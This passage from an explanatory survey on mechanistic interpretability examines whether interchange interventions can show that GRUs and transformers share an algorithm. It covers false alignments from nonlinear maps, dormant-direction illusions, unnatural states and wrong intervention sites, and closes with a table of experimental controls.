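Linear maps don't fit every algorithm well either. Grant and colleagues tested a third algorithm, which tracks progress towards a fixed end point and divides by the number of demonstrations to set the size of each step. Linear maps reached only 72.2% in a GRU trained with separate tokens and 89.4% in one trained with a shared token. With a rotation, however, this algorithm scored 58.1% in the shared-token task, well above the running count's average of 37%. The choice of map may therefore change which algorithm appears to fit best, although the third algorithm's scores come from a single seed.

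### Maps with no limit at all

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof covers swaps of values that real inputs produce, which is how researchers use DAS in practice. It relies on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
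- Every input gives a different hidden state at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

Such a map can work roughly like a lookup table. Because each hidden state identifies its input, the map can compute the value of every variable in the algorithm and write these values into separate coordinates. After the swap, it looks up the output the algorithm requires and returns a hidden state that produces it. The swap then succeeds regardless of how the network normally uses its states.

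The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could, using reversible neural networks as maps. They first returned to the task of judging whether two pairs of objects match in the same way. With rotations, the scores for two candidate algorithms fell sharply at the network's third layer, which would suggest that the relevant variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With the nonlinear map, the scores were close to perfect at every layer, so this apparent difference between layers disappeared. An untrained network also scored over 80%. One algorithm, which copies the first object, stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small.

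Another experiment tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing sentences in which one of two friends gives something to the other. The hypothesised variable was the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was perfect in untrained models of every size. The map also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31M and 70M models, which never learned the task, but IIA was lower. The theorem does not cover these results because it assumes a network that solves the task.

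Two results suggest how to detect such maps. When the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, IIA was low, so the map had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in line with the 410M model's own accuracy as the model trained, whereas with an eight-layer nonlinear map it was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for this reason, but say they can't justify the preference formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task.

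The same danger applies to swaps between networks. If a flexible map can turn each network's states into the variables of one algorithm, it can also transfer those variables between the networks, even if they compute quite differently. But this only works where some altered state would change the output. In the counting transformers, replacing one hidden state with another natural one hardly affected later responses, so a map would have to produce an unusual state that did.

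A perfect score within one network also doesn't identify its algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues show that several algorithms can align with the same network. So even if a GRU and a transformer both align well with a running count, we can't infer that they share an algorithm, since each might align equally well with a different one. We can directly swap everything that affects behaviour without naming an algorithm, but the result still depends on the map between the networks.

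### Turning on a dormant direction

A linear map can also create an effect that the network's normal computation doesn't produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when researchers search for a subspace by training it to change the output.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 or −1 depending on which of two names came first, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to the second, but it is always 0 on normal inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Neither could carry the answer by itself, but a swap along the diagonal between them can. If the target state is (1, 0), the source state is (−1, 0) and $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, then

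$$\hat h = h^{\text{trg}} + \big(v\cdot h^{\text{src}} - v\cdot h^{\text{trg}}\big)\,v = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1)$$

The inputs differ in the first neuron. Swapping only their diagonal component transfers part of that difference to the second neuron, which changes the output, whereas copying the source's entire state gives (−1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. An experimenter who ran only the diagonal swap would wrongly conclude that the diagonal stores the order of the names.

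Makelov and colleagues found such a subspace in a language model on the same kind of name task, in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing to the answer. MLP layers are especially vulnerable because their hidden neurons contain many directions that the next weight matrix discards. Swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the problem. There, the team found a direction that did appear to carry the order of the names, and they confirmed this with further experiments on the mechanism.

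The same paper also reports the effect in factual recall, and shows that changing activations along a single direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This is a further reason not to treat successful ROME edits in Mamba and transformers as evidence of a shared mechanism.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that most researchers would accept. The dispute is partly about how to describe the same geometry. We could equally say that the layer has two directions that carry the variable and normally cancel out, and the swap changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, but find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs. Their concern applies to comparisons between networks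 under either description, because the variable has no net effect in that layer until someone intervenes.

Testing swaps from each network to the other, as MAS does, wouldn't necessarily expose the problem. If both networks have a disconnected direction and a dormant one, the diagonals that combine them could pass every swap within and between the networks. The shared coordinates would then contain information and have an effect, but through a route that neither network normally uses.

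### States the network never produces

Activating a dormant direction is one way to put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations*, Grant and colleagues altered the states of language models with three methods: DAS, adding the difference between two averages, and rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder. With each method, the altered states were further from natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other.

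Some unnatural states are unavoidable, because swapping coordinates is guaranteed to produce a natural state only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values also occurs naturally. The counting task comes close to meeting this condition, since most counts occur in both phases. Ordinary text is unlikely to meet it, because many of its properties are correlated.

A swap can put a network in a state that never occurs naturally, and whether this matters depends on the claim being tested. A change in the behavioural null space, the directions that don't affect the output, is usually harmless. Likewise, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing a 2 with a 9 may create an unnatural combination of values but won't change the output. Neither case undermines a claim about which coordinates control the output, though either could undermine a claim about the steps inside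 the later layers.

An altered state is harmful when it activates part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small example in which a hidden unit outputs $h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4$ if this is positive, and 0 otherwise. Class A has the natural states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so the unit outputs 0 for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. This output changes the network's answer from B to A, even though the unit is inactive for both natural class A states.

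Steering vectors are also differences between averages, so a translated vector might produce the right behaviour in another model without using the mechanism that normally produces it.

The altered state may also cause errors that the experiment doesn't test for. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal to the example, the same altered state gave answer A when the signal was below 0.75 and a third answer when it was above 0.75. Natural states gave the third answer only at a higher signal. A swap that works on one set of prompts may therefore fail on another, and no finite test can cover every context.

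As a remedy, they propose the counterfactual latent loss that Grant introduced with MAS. They tested a version that applies only to the coordinates carrying the variables, using artificial data with ten classes, two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions. Training the map on behaviour alone gave an IIA of 0.997 and a distance of 0.032 from the natural states. Training it only on this loss gave an IIA of 0.999 and reduced the distance to 0.007.

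Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was almost perfect in both cases, so it couldn't show which map kept the states more natural. When Grant and colleagues trained maps on one group of classes and tested them on another, the maps trained with the new loss transferred better. Across all the maps, those that produced less natural states tended to do worse on the unfamiliar classes. However, the artificial task is very simple, and the loss reduces both harmless and harmful departures from natural states. Grant and colleagues also warn that a silent pathway may still have become active even when the departure is smaller.

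Unnatural states can make a swap fail as well. If the translated values are right but the receiver has never processed that combination, its later layers may respond unpredictably. The failure would then provide little evidence about whether the two networks encode the variable the same way.

### When the map is too rigid

Limiting the map to rotations or other linear functions protects against false success, but only by assuming that networks store information linearly. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports a counterexample. Some GRUs trained to repeat a sequence of tokens distinguished positions in the sequence by magnitude rather than direction.

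Suppose we store three digits in one number, so that the sequence 3, 5, 2 becomes 3.52 and 7, 1, 4 becomes 7.14. Replacing the second digit of the first sequence with the second digit of the other should give 3.12. But a linear map on a single number can only multiply it by a constant, so swapping the result exchanges all three digits together. Isolating the second digit requires identifying and removing the digit before it, which is a nonlinear step.

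Suppose a transformer stores the same three tokens in separate directions. A linear swap of the second token between the transformer and the GRU would fail, even though both networks store the token and use it later. This failure would show that no linear map makes their states interchangeable, but not that the networks share nothing.

Given what Sutter and colleagues found, a map whose form follows from a stated hypothesis is a better option than an unrestricted nonlinear map. For example, Csordás and colleagues learned a scaling factor for each position in the sequence. A map built from these factors can represent information stored by magnitude but has little freedom to act as a lookup table.

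### When the swap is in the wrong place

A swap made in the wrong place fails even if the map between the two models' representations is perfect. Grant and colleagues prove that a transformer needs a new attention layer for each step of a running state, because a layer can use only what the previous layer has computed. A two-layer transformer therefore can't carry a count through twenty steps, so it recomputes the count, and a swap at one position has little effect.

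Their results depended heavily on where they made the swap. Swapping the count in the hidden state after the first layer gave an IIA of only 0.11 to 0.13. Swapping the +1 or −1 that each token contributes to the count, at the embeddings, gave 0.80 in transformers with rotary position encodings (a common way of marking where each token is). This rose to 0.935 when the training sequences contained filler tokens, which prevented the networks from inferring the count from position. The low score for the count is evidence against a stored running count, but it doesn't show that the transformers fail to represent quantity.

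In a one-layer transformer trained on a simplified version of the task, the researchers could intervene on the sum itself. Attention computes a weighted average of the contributions $v_i$ from all tokens, with weights $s_i$. Adding one more response token's contribution changes the result to

$$\frac{s_rv_r+\sum_i s_iv_i}{s_r+\sum_i s_i}$$

where $r$ is a response token. In this way they could move the end marker with 100% accuracy, though no token in the input had changed. The count here is neither in one hidden state nor in one token, but in the total that attention computes.

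Other features of the networks and the data can also lower a score. In GRUs trained on the counting task, wider hidden states generally gave a higher IIA, even among networks that solved the task. IIA also fell gradually for larger counts and for larger differences between source and target counts, perhaps partly because the map's training data contained more small counts. A comparison between a narrow GRU and a wide transformer, or between networks tested on different ranges of counts, could therefore show a difference that architecture did not cause.

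### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare networks without swapping states or proposing an algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can't examine every such network, so they make variants of the two networks they want to compare by changing or removing components that don't affect the task, which should leave the algorithm intact.

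They then ask whether each network's states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well linear maps can predict each network's states from the other's. If $p$ is the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer, their score, called congruity, is

$$C = 1-|2p-1|$$

If the two networks share an algorithm, each network's own variants should be closer to it than the other's only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

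Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions.

GPT-2 and Pythia models were also compared on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that each family solves this task consistently, but differently from the other. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them.

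All of these networks were transformers, so it is unclear how well the method would work across architectures. A GRU and a transformer might implement the same algorithm but arrange their states differently, which would make congruity low. Researchers don't have to name the algorithm to use the method, but they must know which components matter before they can make variants. According to Sun and Toneva's theory, similar states are good evidence of a shared algorithm only when the algorithm's possible implementations are much alike. If any map is allowed, as in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, almost any network counts as an implementation and the comparison becomes uninformative.

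### Controls for a cross-architecture test

Researchers have to rule out other explanations for a successful swap before they claim that a GRU and a transformer can exchange a variable. If the swap fails, they have to show that the same procedure would have worked had the variable been there to exchange before they claim that the networks can't exchange it. The table lists a control for each source of error.

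| Possible error | Control |
|---|---|
| A flexible map creates the agreement | Fix the type of map in advance, report rotations alongside anything more flexible, and repeat the test on untrained networks |
| The map fits several algorithms | Test rival algorithms with the same map, including one that should fail |
| The map memorises its training examples | Test on counts, names or other values that the map has never seen |
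| The map solves the task itself | Compare IIA with each network's accuracy when nobody intervenes |
| The swap activates a dormant direction | Replace the whole state at the same site within each network, and check that the swapped direction affects the output on normal inputs |
| The altered states are unnatural | Measure their distance from natural states, with the distance between two natural samples as the baseline, and repeat the swap in other contexts |
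| The map is too rigid | Check that swaps work within each network, then try a map designed for a specific nonlinear code |
| The site is wrong | Try several layers and pairs of positions, and swap many positions together |
| Width, training or the choice of values lowers the score | Match the networks on size and accuracy, use the same values, and compare with pairs that differ only in seed |

Swaps within each network are particularly important when a swap between architectures fails. If a count can't be moved between two runs of the same transformer at a given site, then failing to move a GRU's count into that site is no evidence that the two networks encode the count differently.
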